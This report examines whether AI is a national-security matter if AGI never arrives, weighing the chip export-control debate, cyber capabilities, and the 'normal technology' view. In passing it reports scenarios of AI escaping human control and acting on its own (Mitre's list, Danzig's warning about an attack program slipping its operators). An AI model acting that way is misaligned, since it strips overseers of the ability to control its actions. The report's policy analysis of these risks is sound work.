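# Does AI matter for national security if AGI never arrives?

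## The question and its terms

Armed forces and intelligence services already use artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build the most capable systems say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the security debate since 2024 has been about which country will reach AGI first and what it could then do to the others.

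Suppose that AGI never arrives and progress levels off, so that the models of 2035 are somewhat better than those on sale at the end of 2026 but still fail at a good share of what people do at work. A defence ministry would still have to decide how far to rebuild its networks against intruders who use AI, and whether to buy weapons and planning software that depend on it. A trade ministry would still have to decide whether to allow sales of advanced chips to a rival country. The question is whether either ministry would have reason to treat AI as a strategic matter, one that affects the country's safety and its power relative to other countries, or could leave it to the market, as it leaves most software. Some analysts think today's systems are reason enough for concern. Others regard AI as an ordinary technology whose effects depend on how widely people adopt it and on who has the chips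 to run it.

### Terms

AGI began as a term in technical papers, and its meaning has shifted since, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. OpenAI's Charter defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, uses a less demanding definition in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, though he concedes that this leaves out most actual jobs. The research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*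 (2025), a set of papers on the subject. Its editors found that most definitions combine human-level performance on tasks that matter, a general range of tasks, and some autonomy. A single system that matched specialists at both auditing a shipyard's accounts and debugging its radar software would be a candidate.

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people in all cognitive tasks. Segal calls it hypothetical in *The AI Balance of Power*. An example would be a system that designed new weapons faster than all the world's laboratories combined. American officials have begun to use the word differently. In a December 2026 statement, three US agencies applied "super intelligence", or SI, to the leading models American companies already have, The Paypers reported in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). An official who mentions SI may therefore mean a model that businesses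 can already pay to use.

Such products are frontier models, the most capable models existing at a given time. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days apart in November 2026. A developer trains a model by running very large amounts of data through a program and adjusting the program's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the output improves. Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 on material up to June 2026, so the model has no built-in knowledge of anything later. Running the finished model is called inference. OpenAI's charges for inference with GPT-6.2 Astra are $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model reads and $40 per million it writes. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives these dates and prices.

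Training and inference both use compute, the computing power that chips supply. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips that do most of this work. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Meta's Llama 2 is a well-known example. All eight November releases that TecAdmin lists, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba, are closed, meaning that customers can reach them only through a provider's servers. This matters for security because a provider can cut off a customer, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

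A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across the whole economy and leads to further inventions. OpenAI points out in a paper on international security that such technologies, together with long-run shifts in economic strength, have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. If AI is one of these technologies, it could change the relative positions of states without any single moment of arrival.

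### Four claims in one phrase

People who say that AI "matters strategically" may be making any of four claims: that a capability exists, that it changes what a state or group can do, that it shifts the balance between states, or that it justifies a particular policy. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the next. A case from the start of December 2026 shows how one can be true without the others.

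On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day the NSA told the owners and operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). That encryption should withstand attacks from both ordinary computers and the quantum computers engineers hope to build.

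The claim that a capability exists is the best supported one here. The companies reported the findings, and the agencies assessed them with the companies, but they did not name the affected systems, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

It is less clear whether the discoveries change what anyone can do. Analysts call such a change uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with AI than without it. Here, uplift would mean that a spy agency could read messages this year that it could not read last year. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. According to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*, Anthropic said its own published results had no practical consequences for today's security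 systems.

The balance between states would shift only if one side also gained more than the other and held the gain long enough to use it. American companies made these discoveries and told their own government, which gives Washington a head start on repairs. But *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, from CBS News, quotes an NSA release warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. A thief who copied an unpublished method from an AI company would also shorten the head start.

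Finally, the policy can be sound even though nobody has shown uplift. New encryption takes years to install. Quantum computing had already given the government a reason to install it, and a June 2026 order set agencies a 2035 deadline. The AI findings made this existing plan more urgent, and the agencies did not need to assume anything about AGI. But this reasoning does not justify every policy. The case for a ban on chip sales, for example, would also depend on whether access to chips determines who obtains the capability, which is itself disputed.

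### Why AGI came to dominate the debate

Mitre and Predd recall in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that a decade ago few people expected AGI in their lifetimes. Then the leading companies made it their declared goal, and their models kept improving. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues from these two facts that broad human-level capability is likely if the trends continue and the companies do what they say. Many leaders of the frontier companies also trust scaling laws, the observation that models improve at predictable rates as developers add size, data and compute. Segal writes that if those laws hold, superintelligence could come within three to five years, though he adds that it is "not a given".

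Governments were badly placed to check such expectations because the expertise and the money were in private firms. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global risks, said in a RAND interview that the technologists raising the alarm were "a little out of their depth" on national security, while many security officials did not know where the technology was heading. RAND tried to close this gap with exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers in a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

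The case for preparing for AGI also rested largely on the size of the stakes. Mitre declines to guess whether AGI is a few years off, decades off or impossible, and argues that the consequences would be so profound that the government should prepare anyway. This is ordinary, reasonable contingency planning, but the same reasoning applies to almost any catastrophe that someone can describe, so a ministry with a fixed budget has to estimate how likely each one is before it can decide how much to spend.

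Lindsay (2025) gives a less flattering explanation in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, which is that AI firms sell more and defence contractors win more contracts when officials fear losing a race to superintelligence. Lawfare noted that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay did much to spread that fear, was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the essay's thesis. A financial interest does not make an argument wrong, but it may help explain why duller problems on Lindsay's list, such as officers trusting automated systems too much, have had less attention.

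### The view that AGI is what counts

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, sets out the boldest version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a country that falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but that one that falls behind in superintelligence could not. In *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects AGI to speed up AI research, with vastly superhuman systems following about a year later. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then compress a century of military development into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost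 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He writes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and that a few months might be enough if progress were fast enough. He thinks the leader could disarm even a nuclear power, using sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage launchers, and factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile. On this view, today's models matter mainly as steps toward superintelligence.

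Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, made a more cautious case to a US Senate subcommittee. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He described five problems that AGI might pose. It might produce a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyber strike so complete that the victim could not retaliate in kind. It might shift power more gradually, as armed forces adopted it at scale and it changed the balance between hiding and finding, or between precision and mass. It might help people without expertise make dangerous weapons. It might escape human control and act on its own. And the pursuit of AGI might start a war if one government believed that another was about to gain a decisive lead. Mitre argued that a strategy has to address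 all five problems together, because a crash programme to secure the American lead could provoke China to race, while a moratorium to prevent loss of control could let China move ahead.

James Fearon, a contributor to the RAND and Perry World House papers, replies directly to Aschenbrenner's nuclear claim. He argues that even a state with an enormous AGI-driven advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because no state could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. If Fearon is right, "complete dominance" would be out of reach between the United States and China, where it would matter most, though a large conventional advantage over states without nuclear weapons could remain. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that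 leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if the strike was never possible.

Not every problem on Mitre's list depends on AGI. A cyber strike that prevents all retaliation, or a machine that acts as an independent power, would require something close to AGI, but a model that helps a novice write malware would not. On gradual shifts in power, Mitre relies on the history of earlier military technologies, in which adopting an invention mattered more than making it first. Systems that nobody would call AGI could therefore cause weaker forms of several of his problems.

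### Where AI stands in late 2026

Some prominent people say that AGI is already here. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that it had. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The AI researcher Gary Marcus made the same complaint and said that Astra met only one or two of his ten criteria, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that human testers almost always solve, Astra scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7 percent under the standard conditions used to compare companies. ARC Prize,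 the non-profit that runs the test, says that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI also says that Astra can find unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems and build working attacks largely by itself, a claim that matters to a defence ministry whether or not Astra counts as AGI. Mollick calls a newer model, Fable 5.2, "almost" AGI, with gaps in many kinds of task. An Anthropic mathematician says that he and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and Ars Technica thought the proof seemed solid, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects progress to accelerate again in 2027, as Business Standard reported in *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Lindsay, who reserves the word AGI for a single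 system that exceeds people in every cognitive field, put the chance of its appearing by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. These people disagree partly about what AGI means and partly about what AI will do next, and neither disagreement looks close to being settled. This report therefore supposes that AGI is never reached, without predicting it, to see which reasons for treating AI as a strategic matter still hold. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman use scenarios in much the same way to test policies.

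## The case that present AI systems are enough for concern

With AGI set aside, any case for treating AI as a strategic matter has to start from systems that people can use already or will be able to use soon. The present-capabilities argument is the claim that what AI can do now, or will soon do on current trends, justifies national-security policy without any premise about AGI. Its supporters have developed it largely in the dispute over whether American companies should sell advanced AI chips to China, so the policy at the end of it is often an export control, a legal limit on selling specified goods abroad. In this argument the four claims separated earlier become four steps, and the claim about the balance between states narrows to one about rivals' access:

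1. A present system has a capability that matters for security.
2. Using that capability has a real effect on operations.
3. A government can delay or limit its rivals' access to the capability.
4. The policy that does so is worth what it costs.

### How each step could fail

A company's announcement does not establish that a capability exists. A model may find software flaws that nobody could exploit, or that older and cheaper tools would also have found. The argument fails at this step if independent testers cannot reproduce the ability on systems like those in daily use.

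A real capability can also make little difference in a conflict. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that people have long described cyber weapons as strategic, but that attackers have almost always used them for tactical ends. He gives three reasons: attackers could not predict their operations' effects with confidence, had to work within complicated secrecy rules, and could not assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents, systems that pursue goals with some autonomy, to help mainly by easing the shortage of experts. But a commander with a thousand expert-level agents might still not know whether a planned blackout would last an hour or a month, and would hesitate to build a war plan around it. If that uncertainty limits attackers more than the shortage of experts does, a large improvement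 in hacking would only slightly change what states can achieve with it.

The access step fails if the rival already has what it needs, can make it at home, or can get it another way, such as by downloading an open-weight model or stealing a closed one. It also fails if the delay is too short for anyone to use.

A ban on sales loses revenue, encourages the rival to build its own industry and may bring retaliation. A measure with fewer drawbacks might achieve as much. Nvidia's Jensen Huang would rather have American and Chinese researchers agree on what not to use AI for. In *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider calls this naive and recalls that a truce on hacking between Presidents Obama and Xi lasted perhaps three months.

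Each step adds uncertainty. If each of the first three steps has an 80 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the chance that all three hold is about 51 percent. A cheap policy could easily be worth adopting at those odds, but an expensive one would need a large benefit.

### Patel's version: earlier arrival and more copies

In *Jensen Huang*, his April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a version of the argument that many analysts then took up. He said at the start that he did not know whether selling chips to China was good or bad, and that he liked to play devil's advocate against his guests. When he interviewed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a supporter of export controls, he took the other side and asked why America and China could not both have powerful AI. His case against Huang is therefore better read as a test of Huang's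 position than as his own settled view.

Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from general release because it was so good at finding software flaws. Patel asked whether China would threaten American security if it had enough chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

A laboratory with more compute can reach a given level of capability sooner. American laboratories had more, so one of them, Anthropic, reached the Mythos level first and could let American companies use the model to repair their software before a rival had a comparable one. Patel accepted that Chinese laboratories could eventually train such a model too, but said extra chips would let them do so sooner, leaving defenders less time to prepare.

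Suppose a training run would take 12 months using all of a laboratory's chips. With 50% more chips, it would take 8 months, and defenders elsewhere would lose 4 months of preparation. (Real projects do not scale so neatly, because they also need data, experiments and people.) How much those 4 months matter depends on the defender. A browser company that can send a repair to its users within weeks would finish without them, while a water utility that replaces its control equipment every 15 years would hardly have begun even with them. Delay helps most where owners need the extra time to complete their repairs and can complete them within it.

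Time may be especially valuable now. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, released in June 2026, concludes that near-term advances will probably favour attackers, because they reduce the time, expertise and effort an attack requires. Giovanni Vigna, one of the experts involved, added that with investment and collaboration AI might shift the advantage to defenders. If both judgements are right, a delay during the dangerous period is worth more than the same delay later, provided someone funds the repairs in the meantime.

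Patel also said that the number of AI copies matters, since a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand. Inference compute limits how many copies of a trained model can work at once. Schneider agrees with Patel and sees no reason why additional compute would stop being useful to armed forces past a certain point.

Patel's own figures imply a smaller gap than a million copies against a thousand. He had just cited estimates that China had about a tenth of America's compute. If both countries used the same share of their compute to run the same model, America would have about ten times as many copies. Extra copies help most when the work divides into separate jobs, such as probing thousands of different companies, because many copies searching a single program will often find the same flaws.

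Getting a model earlier and running more copies of it are separate advantages. If a Chinese agency stole the parameters of an American model, it would eliminate the American head start at once, but it could run only as many copies as its chips allowed. A country with plenty of chips but no comparable model could run many copies, but only of a weaker model. Evidence that China is catching up in model quality therefore weakens the argument from earlier arrival but leaves the argument from more copies mostly intact.

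### A claim about margins

Huang replied that China already had more compute than the threat required. He also accused Patel of going to extremes, as if America would lose everything by selling China any compute at all. Patel answered that his argument did not depend on "some key threshold of compute" and that "any marginal compute is helpful".

The marginal unit is the next one added to what someone already has. By Patel's reasoning, the next shipment matters whether China has ten thousand advanced chips or a million, as long as it would let Chinese laboratories train a slightly better model or run a few more copies. To answer him, Huang would have to show that the next shipment adds almost nothing, perhaps because Chinese factories would otherwise have supplied equivalent chips, and not just that China already has a lot of chips. Huang did also argue along those lines.

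A claim about marginal effects is weak because it gives their direction but not their size. Huang objected that one could say the same about memory chips or electricity, and that any extra sale also helps American industry. He and Patel can both be right about direction. A shipment might add a little to China's capacity for hacking and a little to the strength of American chipmakers, and a government would still have to estimate which effect was larger. Patel acknowledged this when he described the issue as whether the benefit of sales outweighed the harm. He then set the benefit aside and asked Huang to admit that there was some harm, which was a reasonable request but did not address how the two compared.

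The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, judged Patel's argument coherent but said that it "relies on a lot of assumptions". He also gave a military reason that does not involve AGI, which is that an American edge in AI could help to balance China's superiority in manufacturing physical weapons such as drones. This makes the argument more concrete but adds the assumption that skill at hacking can compensate for a shortage of drones. Schneider doubts that cyber weapons can do this. He writes that no future version of Mythos will keep the Strait of Hormuz open, and that a country under attack can disconnect important networks from the internet or fall back on hardwired communications.

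### Mowshowitz: belief in AGI is not required

Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the White House on AI, claimed that anyone's reaction to Jensen Huang's interview with Dwarkesh Patel could be predicted from whether they expected AGI soon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) partly disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He accepts that expectations about AGI are, and should be, a major factor, but says nobody has to believe in AGI or superintelligence to think Huang is wrong about export controls.

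Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who finds AGI plausible within about ten years should find Huang's case completely unconvincing. Someone who thinks AGI is further off, perhaps indefinitely, should be more receptive to Huang but should still reject his conclusion. Mowshowitz considers Huang's arguments strong only for a person who also thinks it will not matter much who holds most of the compute, or whose models and applications people use. He thinks that position was already untenable given the models available by April 2026.

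He first argues that as long as Nvidia cannot meet demand for its chips, every chip it sells to China is one it does not sell to an American customer. His second reason is that access to compute will be central to economic productivity and technological progress even if AI remains an ordinary tool, because the gains go to whoever runs and uses the models. His third reason is national security, and he gives Mythos as the example.

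Only the last of these depends on AI being dangerous. The argument from scarcity applies to any input that both countries want and neither can get enough of, and it holds only while the shortage lasts. Mowshowitz recognises this limit and suggests, as a compromise, that the two sides could discuss selling the remainder once Nvidia can satisfy Western demand. The argument from productivity depends on American companies and agencies making good use of the chips they keep. If they did not, holding back a shipment would slow China without helping the United States much.

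Krishnan was describing how people reacted and Mowshowitz was describing what the argument requires, so both can be right. Still, Mowshowitz expects superintelligence, which may incline him to find the supporting reasons persuasive. His finances seem to give him the opposite incentive, because he discloses that he owns Nvidia shares and he is arguing against sales the company wants to make.

Agreement among specialists on export controls is also weaker evidence than it looks. Dean Ball advised the White House on technology in 2025 and later moved to OpenAI, according to a profile by River Page in The Free Press. He calls himself an accelerationist, meaning he favours rapid AI development, and he thinks Huang mostly failed to make his case. But Mowshowitz also quotes him complaining that young policy researchers can hardly be taken seriously unless they support export controls. If he is right,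 too few capable people may have worked on the best arguments for selling chips.

### Danzig: an advantage that perishes

Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, also sees urgency, but his argument doesn't depend on keeping anything from China. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025, he notes that AI automates both repairing software and attacking it. Experts disagree about which will benefit more, but Danzig says that either way, the side that moves first gains a "significant but perishable" advantage.

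Suppose two countries get access to the same new model on the same day. One starts using it on its government networks that week, while the other takes six months to settle which office will pay for it. The faster country can fix flaws in its systems before the slower one is ready to exploit them. It can also plant hidden means of attack in the slower country's software, which Danzig thinks could deter any kind of attack. The advantage fades as the slower country catches up and searches its own systems, until a better model appears and the contest starts again.

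Danzig argues that American officials are the people who most need to change. He noted that by mid-2025 competitors' models, such as China's DeepSeek and Kimi, were close behind American ones. When access is roughly equal, who gains depends on how quickly each side puts the models to use. He wants more experts in senior government posts, wider working knowledge among officers, and closer relations with AI companies. He adds that the Pentagon undervalues cyber operations because, unlike land, sea, air and space, they have no armed service of their own to argue for them. A government could do all of this without limiting chip sales to China, so Danzig's reasoning can hold even if the access step fails.

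Danzig's advantage also differs from the one that drives fears of an AGI race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute that race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an "overwhelming and enduring" lead. Someone who believes this may accept great risks to win once. If each lead is temporary, a state that loses one round can recover in the next, and being able to keep adopting new tools matters more than winning once. Schneider likewise thinks that a first mover's edge in software is short-lived. The two halves of Danzig's advantage probably fade at different rates, though, because a flaw that a defender has repaired usually stays repaired, while a hidden means of attack is useful only until the victim finds it.

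Danzig sets aside the question of whether AI favours attack or defence, which works for deciding whether to hurry but less well for deciding what to buy. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the net advantage will differ from tool to tool and that decisions about research and deployment can shape it. A government that hurried to stockpile attacks would push that balance in a different direction from one that hurried to repair software. Danzig also warns of accidents. If an AI system launched a cyber attack, the victim might not be able to tell whether the strike was deliberate or the program had escaped its operators' control.

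Danzig is particularly critical of officials who put off action because they expect AGI to change everything soon. He says AGI will not arrive like the Messiah and sweep everything away, and ChinaTalk's introduction summarises his view as being that reliance on a "messianic" AGI is "a strategic error". He calls AI "spiky" because he expects it to progress quickly in some tasks and slowly in others. He compares the officials to members of the Joint Staff in the 1990s who resisted vaccinating troops against anthrax because they preferred to wait for a vaccine against all biological threats. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg told them that no such vaccine was coming.

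Danzig's co-interviewer, Teddy Collins, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, had seen the opposite failing more often. Officials would tell him they understood how important AI was, then propose using it to speed up one existing process by 30 percent over 18 months. Danzig replied that this was part of the same problem. His answer to both failings is to build expertise with existing tools, because an organisation that can absorb those will be better prepared for whatever comes later.

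### Forecasts hidden in "near-term"

A sceptic could accept all the claims about Mythos and still object to arguments from "near-term capabilities". The phrase can cover models on sale today, models that companies have built but not released, and models that people expect in three years because recent ones have improved so quickly. An argument that starts with a present model and ends with the dangers of the next few years assumes fast progress. Fast progress is also the main reason people give for expecting AGI soon, so the argument would rely on much of the same evidence as AGI forecasts, even if it never mentioned AGI.

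Some arguments for treating AI as a security concern now rely partly on predictions. Ball's point, as Mowshowitz relays it, rests both on what AI can reasonably be expected to do in the next few years and on strategic effects that are "already there today". Patel told Huang that there were "these few critical years" and, when Huang asked which years he meant, spoke of models that were going to be able to carry out all the cyber attacks. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, defends export controls as a way to keep a lead through a "critical window" of perhaps 12 to 18 months. To call a window critical is to predict that something important will happen during it or soon after. Even Danzig, who emphasizes the present, expects AI to bring about changes as large as the rise of the market economy in perhaps less than a decade.

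The forecast affects Patel's two points differently. If models stopped improving tomorrow, Chinese laboratories would eventually reach the same level, and no later American model would restore the lead. Defenders would meanwhile repair the flaws that models of that quality can find, so the head start would have given only one period of preparation. The difference in the number of copies would last as long as the difference in compute. If models keep improving, each new one brings another head start. The case for chip controls therefore depends heavily on continued progress if the aim is to gain time, and much less if the aim is to limit the number of copies.

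The argument based on systems already deployed requires only the modest predictions that their capabilities will not go away and that rivals will obtain them sooner or later. The spread of an existing technology is easier to predict than the abilities of one that nobody has built. These predictions are enough to justify repairing software, testing the models that agencies use, and training people to work with them. They give weaker support to a ban on chip sales to China, because chips that Nvidia sold there today would remain in use for years, mostly to train and run models that do not yet exist. To justify the ban by present capabilities alone, its supporters would have to show that the harm from China running more copies of today's models would outweigh the lost sales.

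Those who argue from trends can fairly reply that every policy involves a forecast, including a ministry's plan that assumes no further progress. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* concedes that nobody can know AI's exact trajectory and concludes that policymakers should debate the merits of competing strategies. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, also admit that the precise capabilities and timing of AI-run cyber operations are unknown, but advise governments to prepare for them anyway. Five months after their report appeared in November 2025, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model claimed to have some of the capabilities the report had treated as a future problem.

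That episode is a reason to take short-range forecasts seriously. It gives much less reason to rely on forecasts several years ahead, so governments should stake less on those. Hodgson and his colleagues ask for a decision-making framework, which costs little and would be useful even if progress stalled. A ban on chip sales costs more, and more of its benefit would come later. Anyone who cites Mythos to defend such a ban should be able to say whether it would still be worth the cost if no later model were better than Mythos.

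## The case that AI is a normal technology

Patel, Mowshowitz and Danzig all start from what a model can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a model's abilities are a poor guide to how soon it will change anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025.

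"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and predicts that it will transform economies over decades. The paper also counts electricity and the internet as "normal", so the term allows for large effects. It says that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but that a sudden improvement in models is unlikely to cause an equally sudden change in society.

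In a follow-up essay summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called it "seductive but misguided" to treat AGI as a milestone, because it is not a clear threshold and AI's effects will depend on long-term diffusion. They had already argued that the target would keep moving. If AGI means a system that can do all economically valuable work, the list of valuable work will change as machines take over some of it, because that work becomes cheap and people turn to other tasks. A government that accepted this argument would spend less effort guessing when AGI will arrive and more measuring how fast firms and public agencies adopt the AI systems they can already buy.

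### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its social effects into stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides on the World Bank's website, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe the stages with examples, roughly as follows.

| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmark scores | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
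| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps users | Models that can do a task often can't do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps for themselves | Surveys | Users have to learn, and safety takes time |
| Adaptation by society | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends mainly on limits in the stages after invention. They say it would hold even if researchers could speed up invention without limit.

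They illustrate the product stage by contrasting AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. This took more than two decades because they couldn't safely put an unproven car into heavy traffic. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes two sources of delay in his account: developers have to wait for failures to learn from, and people may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime.

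Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to stay slow where mistakes have serious consequences. Their main example is a tool from the hospital-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could pick up on a diagnosis it was supposed to make itself. The case is awkward evidence for slow adoption, though, because hospitals had installed the tool widely before independent researchers found out how badly it worked. A defence ministry might reasonably worry more about officers trusting a supplier's tests than about officers refusing to use AI.

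Narayanan and Kapoor have stronger evidence on office work. They cite a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor think that by some measures generative AI has spread more slowly than the personal computer did. PCs had reached only 20 percent of adults three years after the first mass-market model, but a PC cost far more than a chatbot account, and its owner may have used it for many more hours.

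The argument for the last stage relies on the economic historian Paul David's account of electric power. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos had made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, which required new ways of organising work and of hiring and training people.

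Benchmarks don't show any of this, because they measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to score because there is a correct answer. Preparing a court filing calls for judgement, which is hard to score, but automating it would change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that researchers who concentrate on benchmarks regularly overestimate AI's effects.

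### Arms races, with armed forces left out

Narayanan and Kapoor use "arms race" to mean a contest in which rivals deploy increasingly powerful AI without adequate oversight, so that reckless competitors drive out careful ones. They regard such races between companies as an old problem with known remedies. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators all cut corners on safety until regulators made them bear the costs. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has pulled ahead, while regulators revoked the licence of its more aggressive competitor, Cruise.

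"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries have even less reason to race each other, because a country that rushes unsafe AI onto its roads or into its hospitals will suffer most of the accidents itself. The paper compares AI to nuclear power, which never set off an arms race, and rejects the usual comparison with nuclear weapons.

That comparison works only because "AI as Normal Technology" leaves out armed forces. The essay "explicitly exclude[s] military AI" from its analysis because military AI involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, though it acknowledges that this is an area of concern. Its reassuring point about local accidents does not apply to weapons, since an unsafe hospital system hurts the country that installs it, while a working weapon hurts somebody else. The essay also treats cyberattacks on foreign countries separately, as misuse. It is therefore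 not evidence that AI will hardly affect war, but it does bear on economic strength, on crime and terrorism, and on attempts to keep AI away from rivals.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre reached a similar conclusion about the military. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" and noted that AI takes up only about 1 percent of the American defence budget. He is still worried, and expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyber warfare, where AI systems don't have to deal with physical logistics.

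Narayanan has also said that talk of an AI arms race between America and China "verges on absurd". He argues that knowledge of how to build powerful models spreads quickly, that researchers around the world are already building them, and that nobody can keep secrets on that scale. This is a good reason to doubt that either country can monopolise the methods, but a weaker reason to think the two will end up equal, because they would still differ in compute. Governments may also run a race that neither can win. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests that the metaphor persists partly because the leading companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, which observers project onto their countries. On this account, the metaphor is particularly harmful to smaller powers because it reduces their AI policy to choosing a side.

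### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Non-proliferation policies try to limit how many people or states can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor count export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models among these policies, and they want policymakers to reject the whole approach. They say the knowledge is already widespread, states and rich companies can readily afford to train a leading model despite the high price, and falling costs will make enforcement harder each year. If controls succeeded, everyone would depend on a few models, and one flaw could expose them all, as computer worms once spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. Narayanan adds in his slides that shocks would come more suddenly when the controls failed.

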